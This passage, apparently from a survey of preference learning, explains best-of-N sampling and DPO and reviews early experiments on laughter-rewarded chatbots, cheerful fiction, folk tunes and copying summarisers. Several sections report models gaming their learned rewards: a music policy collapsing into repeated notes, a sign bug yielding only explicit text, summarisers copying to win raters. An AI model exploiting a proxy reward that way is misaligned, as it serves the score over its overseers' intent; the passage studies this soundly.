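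Stiennon and colleagues worked this way in 2020, although they called it offline. Their first reward model trained on 10,790 comparisons, all involving summaries from an early fine-tuned model. Later batches added comparisons involving summaries from newer models, including more than 8,000 in which both summaries came from the same preference-trained policy. Each new reward model trained on everything collected so far. The researchers had no systematic plan for which models to sample and thought a simpler approach would probably have worked as well.

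### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling and direct preference optimization (DPO) are alternatives to RLHF that also use comparisons. In *Humor in AI*, Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2024) tested all three methods on captions for New Yorker cartoons. A later section covers the results.

Best-of-N sampling uses the reward model but does not train a policy. The starting model writes N outputs, the reward model scores them, and the program keeps the one with the highest score. If one joke in ten is good, as in the joke collection, and the reward model always recognises a good joke, the chance that the kept joke is good is 1 − 0.9^N, or 57% for 8 jokes and 88% for 20.

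It also moves the output away from what the starting model would normally write, and the distance has an exact formula if no two outputs tie:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Best-of-8 sampling is 1.2 nats from the starting model, best-of-64 is 3.2, and best-of-512 is 5.2. Going from 8 to 512 samples takes 64 times as much work and adds only 4 nats, so best-of-N is a mild form of optimisation at any practical N.

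The two methods also differ in when they need extra compute. Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days to train their largest policy with reinforcement learning, but afterwards it wrote each summary only once. Best-of-N needs no such training, but it has to generate and score N outputs for every request. It is convenient for testing a reward model because PPO cannot have caused a bad result. It also uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every score would leave its choice unchanged, whereas in RLHF it would have the same effect on the ideal policy as halving β.

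Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries from best-of-N and PPO at the same average reward, and raters judged them to be of similar quality. The PPO policy had a higher KL divergence from the starting model, so different methods can produce different amounts of improvement at the same KL divergence.

### Direct preference optimization

DPO does without both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the formula for the ideal policy and solved it for the reward:

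$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

This means that any policy can also serve as a reward model. The score of an output depends on how much more probable the policy makes it than the starting model did. Z(x) is still impossible to calculate, but it is the same for every output to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two scores, so Z(x) cancels out. Putting the remaining terms into the pairwise loss gives the DPO loss:

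$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\rho(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\rho(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The joke example shows that this works. At a β of 0.5, the ideal policy made good jokes 4.51 times as probable as before and other jokes 0.61 times as probable. The logarithms of those numbers, 1.51 and −0.49, differ by 2. Multiplying that difference by β gives 1, the original difference in reward between good jokes and other jokes.

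Training with this loss makes the chosen output more probable relative to the rejected one, with larger changes for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model produce incoherent text. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the loss needs no separate KL penalty because including the starting model in the formula imposes one implicitly.

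Unlike RLHF, the basic form of DPO is offline. The policy learns from a fixed set of comparisons, much as it would in supervised fine-tuning, and does not have to generate text while it trains. RLHF can use the same comparisons to train on prompts that no rater has seen, because its reward model can score new outputs. DPO's loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two outputs change relative to each other, so it can fall even if both become less probable, as long as the rejected output's probability falls by a larger factor.

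Rafailov and colleagues compared the two methods on Reddit summaries, using the comparisons from the 2020 project and a model of about 6 billion parameters. They had GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, judge the results against summaries written by the Reddit users. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%, each at its best setting. People who compared the two directly preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's did 26% of the time.

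These results show that DPO, a much simpler method, can match PPO on short summaries, but the margins are small. The results also come from one model size and one implementation of PPO, an algorithm whose performance depends heavily on tuning. Rafailov and colleagues did not establish how DPO would compare on much larger models, or whether it over-optimises in the same way.

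## What did the first experiments on style, laughter and music find?

Three projects in 2019 and early 2020 tried to train models for qualities that are hard to put into a formula. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) rewarded chatbots for people's reactions, including laughter. At OpenAI, Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue fiction in a cheerful or vivid style. Gwern then used OpenAI's code on folk tunes and, briefly, on poems. Raters saw a clear improvement only in the fiction, where 5,000 comparisons were enough to produce it.

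### Chatbots rewarded for laughter

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues aimed to train chatbots without asking users for ratings. Few people press a rating button, but every reply they type gives some hint of whether they are enjoying the conversation.

The MIT team trained more than 40 chatbots on film dialogue and Reddit conversations, put them on a website and collected 14,232 exchanges, each a user's message and a bot's answer. The team then used formulas to score the bots' answers, mostly by what the user typed next. The laughter score was the number of times "ha" appeared in the user's reply, so "haha" counted twice. For sentiment, the team used a program trained on Twitter posts to predict which emojis go with a text. Other formulas rewarded long conversations, long replies from the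 user, answers close in meaning to the user's message, and questions from the bot.

Formulas computed the rewards from stored conversations, without a reward model or anyone comparing outputs, so the team could train a separate bot for each formula from the same data. A network learned to estimate how much reward would follow each possible next word, and a KL penalty kept the bot close to its starting model. When the team trained on all the formulas together without the penalty, the bot asked a question at every turn and made every answer the maximum length, with phrases like "where did you say to me?"

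The team recruited 90 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to test the bots. The workers chatted with each bot for at least three turns and gave 718 ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

Only bots trained with the KL penalty got any laughs, and these were extremely rare, so there was little to learn from. If one reply in 200 contained a laugh, for example, the whole collection would have held about 70.

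The bot rewarded only for laughter scored 1.96 for quality, compared with 2.47 for the one rewarded for positive sentiment in the user. Each figure has a margin of error of 0.3 to 0.4, so some of that gap may be due to chance. The laughter bot scored 3.20 for empathy, about the same as the sentiment bot and well above the 2.42 of a bot trained on users' upvotes and downvotes.

The laughter bot became the most supportive and cheerful of the bots, as measured by phrases like "you're not alone" and "happy for you". It apparently learned to be nice rather than funny. One likely reason is that the stored conversations contained few good jokes, so most laughs followed friendly remarks. Counting "ha"s also can't distinguish laughs at jokes from polite laughs or laughs at nonsensical answers.

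Bots trained on all the formulas together drew more of the rewarded reactions from users than their starting model did, but users did not rate them higher. Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, later published the starting model's quality rating, which was higher than that of any bot trained from it. They also repeated the experiment with 46,061 exchanges, a different starting model and 80 workers, and added "lol" to what counted as laughter.

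| Bot | Quality in the 2019 test | Quality in the 2020 test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.11 | 2.65 |
| Rewarded for the user's positive sentiment | 2.47 | 2.60 |
| Rewarded for laughter | 1.96 | 2.53 |
| Rewarded for upvotes | 2.14 | 2.53 |

In 2020 the laughter bot came close to its starting model but did not do better than it. The larger collection may have helped, but it is hard to tell because the starting model also changed. The bots trained on the combined formulas again drew more laughter and positive sentiment than their starting model.

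Users' ratings dropped most for variety, from 4.05 for the starting model to 3.05 for the laughter bot. Jaques and colleagues suspected that, with so little data, the trained bots had come to stick to the few kinds of conversation that had earned rewards before. They also concluded that their formulas probably did not cover everything that makes a conversation good.

### Cheerful and vivid fiction

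Ziegler and colleagues adopted the KL penalty from Jaques's work, but they had people judge the writing directly. They first trained the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 further on a collection of books. The model then continued excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens with up to 24 new tokens, or about a sentence.

In one version of the task, raters chose the most "positive and happy" of four continuations, considering the moods of the characters and the narrator as well as the events. In the other, they chose the most "vividly descriptive". The researchers told them to look for details that gave a strong sense of how the scene looked, sounded or smelled, and to count only physical ones. The researchers also labelled about 50 example comparisons for raters to learn from.

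They tested the trained models on 1,024 new excerpts. Three raters judged each excerpt, and the majority decided the winner. The table shows how often the model trained on 5,000 comparisons won.

| Opponent | Positive sentiment | Vivid description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before preference training | 88% | 86% |
| Model trained on a review-sentiment classifier | 77% | not tested |
| Model trained on 20,000 comparisons | 48% | 47% |
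| Model trained on 5,000 comparisons collected online | 50% | 48% |

The paper's introduction gives 86% for both styles, but its results table and OpenAI's own announcement give 88% for sentiment.

The classifier in the second row was trained on Amazon product reviews to tell positive reviews from negative ones. It could score any continuation without human raters, and training GPT-2 to score well on it made the text more positive by that measure. But raters preferred the model trained on human choices in 77% of cases, so the classifier's scores were a poor substitute for human judgments of fiction.

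Samples from the paper illustrate what the raters were choosing. In one excerpt, three people walk up to a police counter where a senior constable is studying some papers. In one of GPT-2's original continuations, someone asks if he can help. Somebody smiles in all three of the printed continuations from the model trained for sentiment, and in the third his eyes also twinkle. In an excerpt from the descriptive task, a character called Ailia wonders if it is safe to travel and looks behind her. One trained continuation starts "Kaya crouched low, her eyes wide in the moonlight." It is more vivid, but Kaya does not appear in the excerpt, and the continuation does not resolve whether it is safe to travel.

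These results reflect how well the models learned to satisfy one group of raters. The raters came from Scale AI, the company that had supplied the training comparisons, and followed the same instructions. Ziegler and colleagues called this kind of evaluation "perilous", because a model can learn quirks of the labelling process along with the quality the researchers want. Hired raters also often disagreed with each other. When judging sentiment, two of them picked the same continuation only 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices.

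### Why 5,000 comparisons were enough

A choice among four options carries at most two bits, so 5,000 choices contain at most 10,000 bits, about as much data as 200 words of plain text. That is far too little to teach a model from scratch what a happy scene is, but it may be enough to specify which already-learned distinction to reward.

Ziegler and colleagues suggested this explanation, and it is plausible because novels contain many cheerful and gloomy scenes. The mood of a passage helps to predict its next words, so learning the difference would have helped GPT-2 predict text before any rater was involved.

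The comparison with 20,000 labels fits this explanation, since four times as much feedback made almost no difference. Performance fell only with fewer than 5,000 labels, and for sentiment even 2,500 gave good results. But the KL penalty may also have hidden some of the benefit of extra labels. The researchers held the models at a fixed distance from GPT-2, so a better reward model could change which continuations became more likely but could not move the policy further from GPT-2.

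In another test, the review classifier replaced the raters, and a smaller GPT-2 learned from its choices. The model needed 20,000 to 60,000 choices to score nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's scores. This suggests that 5,000 comparisons can be enough for a model to win most contests against an untuned one without learning everything in the judge's standard.

### The flipped sign

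During this work, a code change introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally produce gibberish, but the model wrote fluent text of the kind the raters had been told to reject.

Training is supposed to maximise the reward model's score minus the KL penalty. Reversing this whole expression would reward the policy both for low scores and for moving away from natural language, and the text would soon become incoherent. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The two reversals seem to have cancelled out for the penalty, so training still kept the policy close to GPT-2 while pushing it towards the lowest scores.

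The sentiment instructions told raters to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive. The policy therefore learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep while the model trained and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested giving raters something like Toyota's Andon cord, which workers can pull to stop the production line.

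The bug also shows that the reward model had learned both cheerfulness and a secondary rule from the instructions. It had learned the secondary rule well enough for the policy to produce the worst text under that rule every time.

### Folk tunes and poems

OpenAI released the code for its style experiments in September 2019. In *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, Gwern describes using the code from November 2019 to January 2020. His tunes were in ABC notation, which represents music as text, with letters for notes, so a language model can learn to compose in it. He used the smallest version of GPT-2, already trained on folk music, and ran it on two graphics cards.

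He had started with poetry but gave up after a few rounds. The poems took too long to judge, and each had different flaws. Fixing them would have required knowledge of the world that he doubted a reward model could learn from comparisons. With music, he hoped that removing repetition alone would be an improvement.

The first obstacle was a rule in OpenAI's code that gave a score of −1 to any continuation without a full stop in the right place. This made sense for sentences from novels, but ABC tunes rarely contain full stops, so every tune got −1 until Gwern found and removed the rule.

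He did all the listening himself. A script played about ten seconds of one tune, then about ten seconds of another, and he chose the better one. He could do about 200 comparisons in an hour before he had to stop. Over 23 rounds of training and rating, he collected 7,429 comparisons in more than 40 hours of listening. The true number is somewhat lower, because he recorded each tie as two ratings, one in favour of each tune.

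Training kept collapsing. The policy would find a pattern that the reward model scored highly, often a single repeated note, and eventually write little else. Gwern had expected repetition to be the easiest fault for a reward model to detect. He added the bad patterns to a blacklist and retrained, but later runs would collapse into different ones. Strengthening the KL penalty changed how the collapse happened but didn't prevent it.

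Gwern stopped the final run shortly before he expected it to collapse, and compared its tunes with the original model's without knowing which was which. The trained model won 93 of 210 comparisons, or 44% (his page says 46%). If the two were equally good, it would have won about 105, give or take 7, so the result is not strong evidence that training made the music worse. But it makes a substantial improvement unlikely, at least to his ear. He also sampled from the two models with slightly different settings, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable. By contrast, removing unnecessary spaces from the training data had improved the tunes immediately.

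### What went wrong with the music

Gwern thought the most likely problem was too few ratings. But the fiction models had done well with 5,000 comparisons, so his 7,429 would be too few only if musical taste takes more comparisons to learn than cheerfulness does.

Later work suggests that it does. In *MusicRL*, Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) trained Google's text-to-music model MusicLM on 300,000 choices by its users. *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (2025) describes this as the largest known collection of its kind. Users typed a description, heard two 20-second clips and could award a trophy to the one they liked better. Evaluators preferred the trained model to the original 74% of the time, excluding ties.

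Even with that much data, the reward model predicted users' choices only 60% of the time. Members of the team did no better when they judged 156 of the pairs. When listeners disagree that often, finding a pattern requires a great many choices. Gwern avoided this problem by being the only listener, although his own taste may have varied from hour to hour.

MusicRL's success does not show that more ratings would have made Gwern's experiment work, because the two projects also differed in other ways. MusicLM was a much more capable model than the one Gwern used, and users compared two clips made for the same description. Cideron and colleagues also found that training on the user preferences started to over-optimise in fewer than 2,000 steps, and they picked a version of the model from before its output got worse.

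Gwern's second explanation was that the two tunes in each of his pairs had nothing in common. OpenAI's raters compared four continuations of the same excerpt, so any difference they noticed had to be in the continuations. Two unrelated tunes may differ in key, rhythm, melody and structure, so a choice between them shows little about which difference mattered. He compared using a shared excerpt to studying identical twins instead of random strangers, which can give the same answer with far fewer people.

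He also regretted how he had handled broken tunes. To save time, he had a script automatically mark a tune as the loser if it would not play or contained a blacklisted pattern. The script produced about 71% of the final 25,508 ratings, so the reward model may have spent most of its training learning to recognise faulty notation instead of good music.

He also set the learning rate and other training settings by intuition, and later wondered if a systematic search would have helped. His hardware limited him to batches of 18 tunes when training the policy, while OpenAI's code used batches of 512 texts, so each update was probably much noisier.

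Gwern did not test these explanations separately. The unrelated pairs and the automatic ratings seem the strongest explanations, since they would account for why he got so much less from a similar number of human judgments. Collecting more ratings in the same way would not have fixed either problem.

### Where the fiction experiment had it easier

OpenAI's raters directly judged the quality the researchers wanted, and they could see it in a single sentence. The MIT team had to infer enjoyment from laughs, which were rare and ambiguous. Gwern wanted to improve whole tunes but could give the model only an overall preference between two unrelated ones. OpenAI's fiction model also started out better prepared for its task, because it had already learned from novels what cheerful and vivid sentences look like.

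Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI also used an easier test. They asked raters which continuation was happier or more vivid, the same question they had used in training, but never asked whether it made a better story. By that standard, the MIT bots trained on the combined formulas would also count as a success, since they got more of the reactions they were trained to get. They disappointed because users also rated the conversation as a whole.

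## Why did the first summarisation models learn to copy?

OpenAI's first summarisation models learned to copy whole sentences because raters preferred summaries that did. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and OpenAI told raters to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Some raters also seem to have treated copying as a quick sign that a summary was safe to choose. In this 2019 project, Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 comparisons for summaries, but needed only 5,000 to make fiction more cheerful or vivid.

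### A reward learned from 2,500 summaries

Böhm, Gao and colleagues (*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, 2019) were training summarisers on human judgments at the same time. They wanted to replace ROUGE, which many researchers then used as the reward when training summarisers by trial and error. They reused ratings that Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang had collected on Amazon Mechanical Turk for *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018). The ratings covered 500 CNN/Daily Mail articles with five summaries each, four written by machines and one by a person.

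ROUGE matched these ratings poorly. Its basic version had a rank correlation of 0.29 with them, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Of the summaries it scored as good, workers rated only 39% as good. The team's reward model, which didn't need a reference summary, reached 0.51 and 56%. It did slightly better when trained on pairs of summaries, using the Bradley-Terry rule, than when trained to predict the ratings themselves.

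Böhm and colleagues then used the reward model to train two summarisers. The first could only select whole sentences from the article, and it got a small bonus for choosing any of the first three. Five readers gave its summaries of 30 articles an average of 2.52 out of 3, compared with 2.27 and 1.66 for two earlier systems trained on ROUGE.

The second summariser selected sentences and passed them to a separate network that reworded them. On 20 articles, three readers preferred the version trained with the learned reward 75% of the time and the version trained with ROUGE 15%. But the rewording introduced mistakes. One summary said that the boxer Mayweather had promised to be on time, when the article said that his opponent, Pacquiao, had made the promise and that Mayweather had been almost two hours late for a workout.

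These tests were small, but they showed that a few thousand rated summaries could produce a better reward than ROUGE. However, Chaganty and colleagues had asked workers about fluency, repetition and overall quality, and left the choice of content for later work. The reward model therefore had little chance to learn whether a summary was true to its article. This mattered less for the first summariser because it could not reword anything.

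### What 60,000 comparisons produced

OpenAI's model had no built-in copying mechanism and could generate any text of up to 75 tokens. It started from GPT-2 and was never trained on the reference summaries. Ziegler and colleagues collected human comparisons while the model was training, and tested it much as they tested the fiction models, on 1,024 texts from each dataset.

The trained model beat the human-written reference summaries 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% of the time on news articles. It also beat a model fine-tuned on those references, 97% of the time on Reddit and 80% on news. But it lost to a program that copied the first three sentences, winning 45% of comparisons on Reddit and 40% on news.

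Ziegler and colleagues found the 96% figure worrying, and much of the reason is visible in the summaries. In one Reddit post, a musician writes about the singer Emma Blackery and gives the TL;DR as "Emma music gud yes very love magic". The trained model skipped the opening sentence, which explains that the post was originally going to be a YouTube comment, and copied the next four, leaving out a single word. The summary is accurate, but it omits that the musician is jealous of her ability and finds her music too upsetting to listen to for long.

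The table shows how many of each model's sentences were copied directly from the source, based on figures OpenAI published with the paper. The last two columns add the preference-trained models to the researchers' accuracy check.

| Source of summaries | Copied sentences, Reddit | Copied sentences, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before further training | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
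| Supervised fine-tuning | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Preference training | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then preference training | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Human reference summaries | 1% | 3% | not checked | not checked |

Ziegler and colleagues called their models "smart copiers" because the models varied which sentences they copied. On Reddit, 28% of summaries started with the same three words as the post, but only 0.2% did when the post opened with a word like "hi" or "okay". For news articles, the figure was 78%, but only 1.4% when the article opened with a label such as "Winner:". GPT-2 already skipped such openings before any raters were involved, so the model may not have learned this from them.

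### Why copying is accurate

A sentence copied whole from an article keeps its names with the right actions. A model that rewords the sentence can mismatch them, and the models of 2019 often did. The fine-tuned ones swapped names or merged sentences that didn't belong together. For example, one wrote "I'm jealous of Emma Blackery's music and I have no clue why," but the writer of the post was jealous of Blackery's ability and had no idea why her music was so moving.

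*FEQA* (2020) also reports that factual errors become more common as a summary's sentences overlap less with the source. Copying removes most opportunities for error, though a copied sentence containing "she" can still mislead if the summary leaves out the sentence that introduced her.

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) point out in *Faithful or Extractive?* that a summariser can be made more accurate simply by making it copy more, so gains in accuracy are hard to interpret. They therefore compared systems with others that copied as much, and found that methods designed to improve accuracy did not consistently do better.

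The 2019 results look much less impressive by that standard. Preference training that started from GPT-2 raised the number of accurate Reddit summaries from 6 to 26 out of 30, but most of the model's sentences were now copies. Training that started from the fine-tuned model, which kept rewording, raised the number only from 8 to 11 on Reddit and from 19 to 20 on news, and gains that small could easily be chance. So there is little sign that the raters' choices taught the model to reword accurately.

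### Instructions that did not mention copying

The raters' instructions said a good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own. A summary was bad if it included information that wasn't in the text or, for news, quotations that didn't appear there word for word. A sentence copied from the text automatically meets most of these criteria.

Ziegler and colleagues' first explanation is that training reinforced copying, which GPT-2 already did occasionally. When GPT-2 copied, the summary was accurate, so raters chose it and the policy learned to copy more.

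According to the formula for the ideal policy, a fairly small preference for copying would have been enough to make the models copy. If each sentence is a separate choice and the reward model adds a fixed bonus for each copied one, a bonus of about 0.6 would raise copying from 8% of sentences to 98% under the KL penalty used for news. Under the weaker penalty used for Reddit, a bonus of about 0.12 would raise it from 4% to 71%. Both bonuses are smaller than the standard deviation of the scores of GPT-2's own summaries, which was 1. The real bonuses were probably larger, because training only approximates the ideal policy.

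This explains why the model copied, why it was so accurate, and why it beat GPT-2 and the fine-tuned model, whose summaries were often false. It doesn't explain why the model that started with supervised fine-tuning copied so much less. On news, that model began with twice GPT-2's rate of copying but reached only 30%. Perhaps fine-tuning had made it assign such high probability to its own wording that switching to copying would have incurred a large KL penalty.

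### Copying as a shortcut for raters

The instructions also don't easily explain why raters rejected the reference summaries. Raters preferred the first three sentences of the original text to the references 97% of the time on Reddit and 89% on news, but the researchers found the references accurate and thought they captured the overall message better.

OpenAI's second explanation is that raters wanted to work quickly, and could work very fast by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it." A copied sentence is easy to recognise, whereas checking a reworded summary means going back to the text and comparing the facts. A reward model trained on such choices would learn to reward copying even when a reworded summary was accurate and more informative.

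The news results are weaker evidence for this shortcut than they first appear. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters much more closely, and those raters had the same preference. In 13 of the 20 strongest cases, the reference left out a key point, and the researchers concluded that the raters' choices were reasonable. A careful rater in 2019 could have made the same choices.

Reddit provides better evidence, and simple copying did badly there in 2020. For the post by the woman with two jobs, the first two sentences scored 7 out of 7 for accuracy but only 3 overall, because they described her and her jobs without reaching the problem. The reference scored 6. If careful raters mark copied openings down like this, their 97% win rate in 2019 suggests that something other than quality drove the choices. Part of the gap may come from the references. Even a careful rater might prefer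 three full sentences to a very short reference like "Emma music gud yes very love magic", and the 2020 team had removed very short references.

Checking for copying also can't explain every choice the raters made. On news articles, the trained model copied nearly all its sentences, but raters still preferred the article's opening 60% of the time. A rater who checked only for copying would have had no reason to favour either. The opening of a news article usually contains the main facts, so raters may well have noticed which sentences mattered more.

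### How often raters and researchers agreed

Ziegler and colleagues also measured how often two people picked the same option out of four. Two of the researchers each judged a sample of 100 questions that five raters had already answered. The paper's appendix gives these results:

| Who was choosing | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |
| A researcher and a rater | 44% | 38% |
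| Two raters | 38% | 46% |
| Random choice | 25% | 25% |

The paper's main text gives the agreement between researchers and raters as 38% for sentiment and 46% for summaries. The appendix gives the same figures for agreement between pairs of raters. The appendix is more detailed and includes margins of error, so the main text probably mislabels the figures. In either version, raters agreed with the researchers much less often than the researchers agreed with each other.

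If the appendix is right, raters agreed with each other about summaries more often than they agreed with the researchers, while for sentiment the reverse was true. We would expect this if the raters shared a way of judging summaries that the researchers did not, such as looking for copied text. This is only a hint, because the figures for agreement between researchers and raters have a margin of error of about five points, and because the sample came from the original GPT-2, which seldom copied whole sentences.

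Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters' answers can still be products of the task instead of real preferences, especially on questions about values. When they removed the least consistent raters from data on harmfulness, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts.

### Checking raters within half an hour

Online collection made it harder to notice the shortcut, because Scale AI typically had only about 30 minutes to return each answer.

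Scale checked its raters with hidden test questions. To make them, a small group of trusted raters judged summaries written by the original GPT-2, and Scale used the cases where they agreed. It mixed these with the real questions and removed freelancers who did badly on them. At the start of training, nobody could tell the tests from the real questions. As the policy changed, its summaries stopped looking like GPT-2's, so a rater could in principle recognise the tests and answer only those carefully. The tests were also poorly suited to catching raters who chose copied text as soon as they saw it, because GPT-2 copied so little.

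The researchers accepted these difficulties because online collection seemed to produce better summaries. On Reddit, raters preferred the model trained online to one trained offline on the same number of comparisons. The preference rate is 71% in the paper's introduction but 64% in its results table. On news, raters preferred the online model 65% of the time. The researchers also found that the offline model's Reddit summaries were often inaccurate.

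This comparison doesn't show how well offline training could have worked with better ratings. Ziegler and colleagues had expected to need online collection, so they used the same fast turnaround for the offline comparisons. More data didn't reliably help either. On Reddit, the model trained on 60,000 comparisons beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. The researchers suspected noise, since two training runs with the same settings can turn out quite differently. They thought data quality limited their results.

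### What might have prevented it

Ziegler and colleagues hoped that batched collection and written corrections would improve the data. A rater who has to name a fault can't finish the task just by spotting a copied sentence.

They doubted that averaging more opinions on each question would solve the problem. Averaging reduces random mistakes, but it doesn't remove a preference for copied text that most raters share.

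Telling raters to penalise copying would have dealt with the first explanation, but it could have created a new shortcut. Copied text is easy to spot, so hurried raters might have rejected it and rewarded reworded summaries without checking whether they were true. In 2020 OpenAI worked much more closely with its raters, but it still asked them to choose between summaries.

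## What changed in the 2020 summarisation experiment?

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained their own raters, paid them by the hour and stayed in touch with them throughout the project. They used larger models, collected comparisons in batches, and started preference training from a model they had already fine-tuned on summaries. The new models no longer relied on copying, and raters preferred the models' summaries to the ones Reddit users had written for their own posts. But the team made all these changes at once, so their results can't show how much each one helped.

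### Similar numbers of comparisons, larger models

The team trained only on Reddit posts, because a model can do very well on news articles by copying from them. They kept posts from forums that a general reader could follow, removed duplicates and long posts, and required the TL;DR to have between 24 and 48 tokens, so that length would matter less in the comparisons. More than 60% of the 123,169 remaining posts came from two forums about relationships, so the model learned what a good summary is from a narrow range of subjects.

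The larger of the two models had 6.7 billion parameters, almost nine times as many as the GPT-2 model OpenAI had used in 2019.

Raters made 64,832 comparisons, close to the 60,000 made in 2019, and each comparison carried less information because the rater chose between two summaries instead of four. A larger number of judgments therefore can't explain the improvement.

### Hiring and training the raters

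OpenAI hired about 80 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale AI and Lionbridge. Before writing instructions, the researchers compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements. New raters went through paid training, in which they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who were too slow or disagreed with the researchers too often did not continue.

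Before reading a post, raters read the summaries alone and wrote down what they thought each one meant. Readers who already know the story fill gaps in a summary without noticing, so this step exposed ambiguities that raters would otherwise have missed. It probably also made the 2019 shortcut less tempting, since raters had to think about what a copied sentence meant on its own. Raters were paid by the hour, so they had no financial reason to rush.

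The researchers kept monitoring raters during the main work. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could see who disagreed with whom. They also answered raters' queries in a chat room, held office hours and video calls, and fired the weakest performers. Most batches included a standard comparison between a fine-tuned model's summaries and Reddit users' summaries to check whether raters' judgements were drifting, and they stayed about the same.

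On pairs of summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter fine-tuned model, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, compared with 25% in 2019, when raters chose among four summaries. The last two columns below rescale both years' figures so that 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect agreement. The 2019 figures come from the appendix of that year's paper.

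| Year | Rater and researcher | Two researchers | Rater and researcher, adjusted | Two researchers, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 38% | 61% | 17 | 48 |
| 2020 | 77% | 73% | 54 | 46 |

The researchers agreed with one another at about the same rate in both years, but by 2020 the raters agreed with the researchers about that often too. The 77% figure comes from one type of comparison, and the estimate across all the training data is 73%.

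Taking the majority view of three raters increased agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected one opinion per pair of summaries so that it could cover more pairs. Removing less reliable raters or low-confidence answers did not improve the reward model, which suggests that even doubtful answers were useful.

High agreement meant that the raters had learned the researchers' idea of a good summary. Stiennon and colleagues thought this was acceptable for summaries, but not for tasks where people disagree about what a model should do. They wrote that the people affected by those tasks should help define good behaviour.

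### How the summaries compared with Reddit users' own

Raters preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter preference-trained model to the Reddit users' TL;DRs 61% of the time. The figure was only 43% for a supervised model ten times that size, and about 70% for the 6.7-billion-parameter preference-trained model.

Summary length accounts for some of that last figure. Raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models learned to write close to the 48-token limit. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a formula that predicts a rater's choice from which models wrote the two summaries and their relative lengths. For summaries of equal length, the larger model's estimated win rate fell to about 65%. Length also explained about a third of its advantage over the supervised model of the same size. The correction is approximate because it assumes that extra length helps every model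 equally.

Raters also scored summaries from 1 to 7. The 6.7-billion-parameter preference-trained model earned a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the users' TL;DRs and 20% for the supervised model. It scored higher than the supervised model on accuracy, coherence and coverage (how much of the important information a summary includes), with the largest gain in coverage.

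The raters who judged these summaries came from the same workforce that had supplied the training comparisons, so the preference-trained models, unlike the supervised ones, had a chance to learn this group's tastes. The raters agreed with the researchers 73% of the time in this evaluation too, which makes it unlikely that the gains came only from learning the raters' quirks. A new group of readers would still have been a stronger test.

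### Why a TL;DR is a modest bar

Reddit users write TL;DRs quickly, for people who can see the full post just above. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up project at OpenAI, acknowledges that these TL;DRs are often not good summaries.

In one example, a 20-year-old man is about to go on his first date, a cycle ride to the beach, and wants to know what to bring and what to do there. He has had a girlfriend for three years, but says they never went on dates. His own TL;DR begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship", which sounds as if he is dating again after a break-up. The preference-trained model wrote "Going on my first ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach", then said he wanted tips and was nervous. Its summary wasn't misleading, though it left out that he had met the woman at a festival a few days earlier.

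A model can beat that TL;DR by reading the post carefully and using the space available. OpenAI said its models had probably not reached human-level performance.

### What happened to the copying

Preference training no longer made models copy heavily from the post. The researchers measured copying as the percentage of a summary's pairs of adjacent words that also appeared, in the same order, in the post. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model, this fell from 49% after fine-tuning to 46% after preference training. For the smaller models, it rose slightly, from 49% to 53%. Base models, which had seen only a few example summaries in their prompts, scored between 61% and 76%.

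The new raters may not be the only reason the 2020 models copied little. In 2019, the model that started from supervised fine-tuning also copied little, so starting from a fine-tuned model may have been enough to prevent copying. But preference training hardly improved that model's accuracy, whereas in 2020 accuracy improved along with everything else. Better judgments from raters are a plausible reason, and so are larger models, which make fewer mistakes when they reword a text.

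### News articles without news training

The team also used the models trained on Reddit to summarise CNN/Daily Mail articles. News had appeared only in the models' pretraining data. Raters scored the summaries from 1 to 7.

| Summaries | Average length in characters | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
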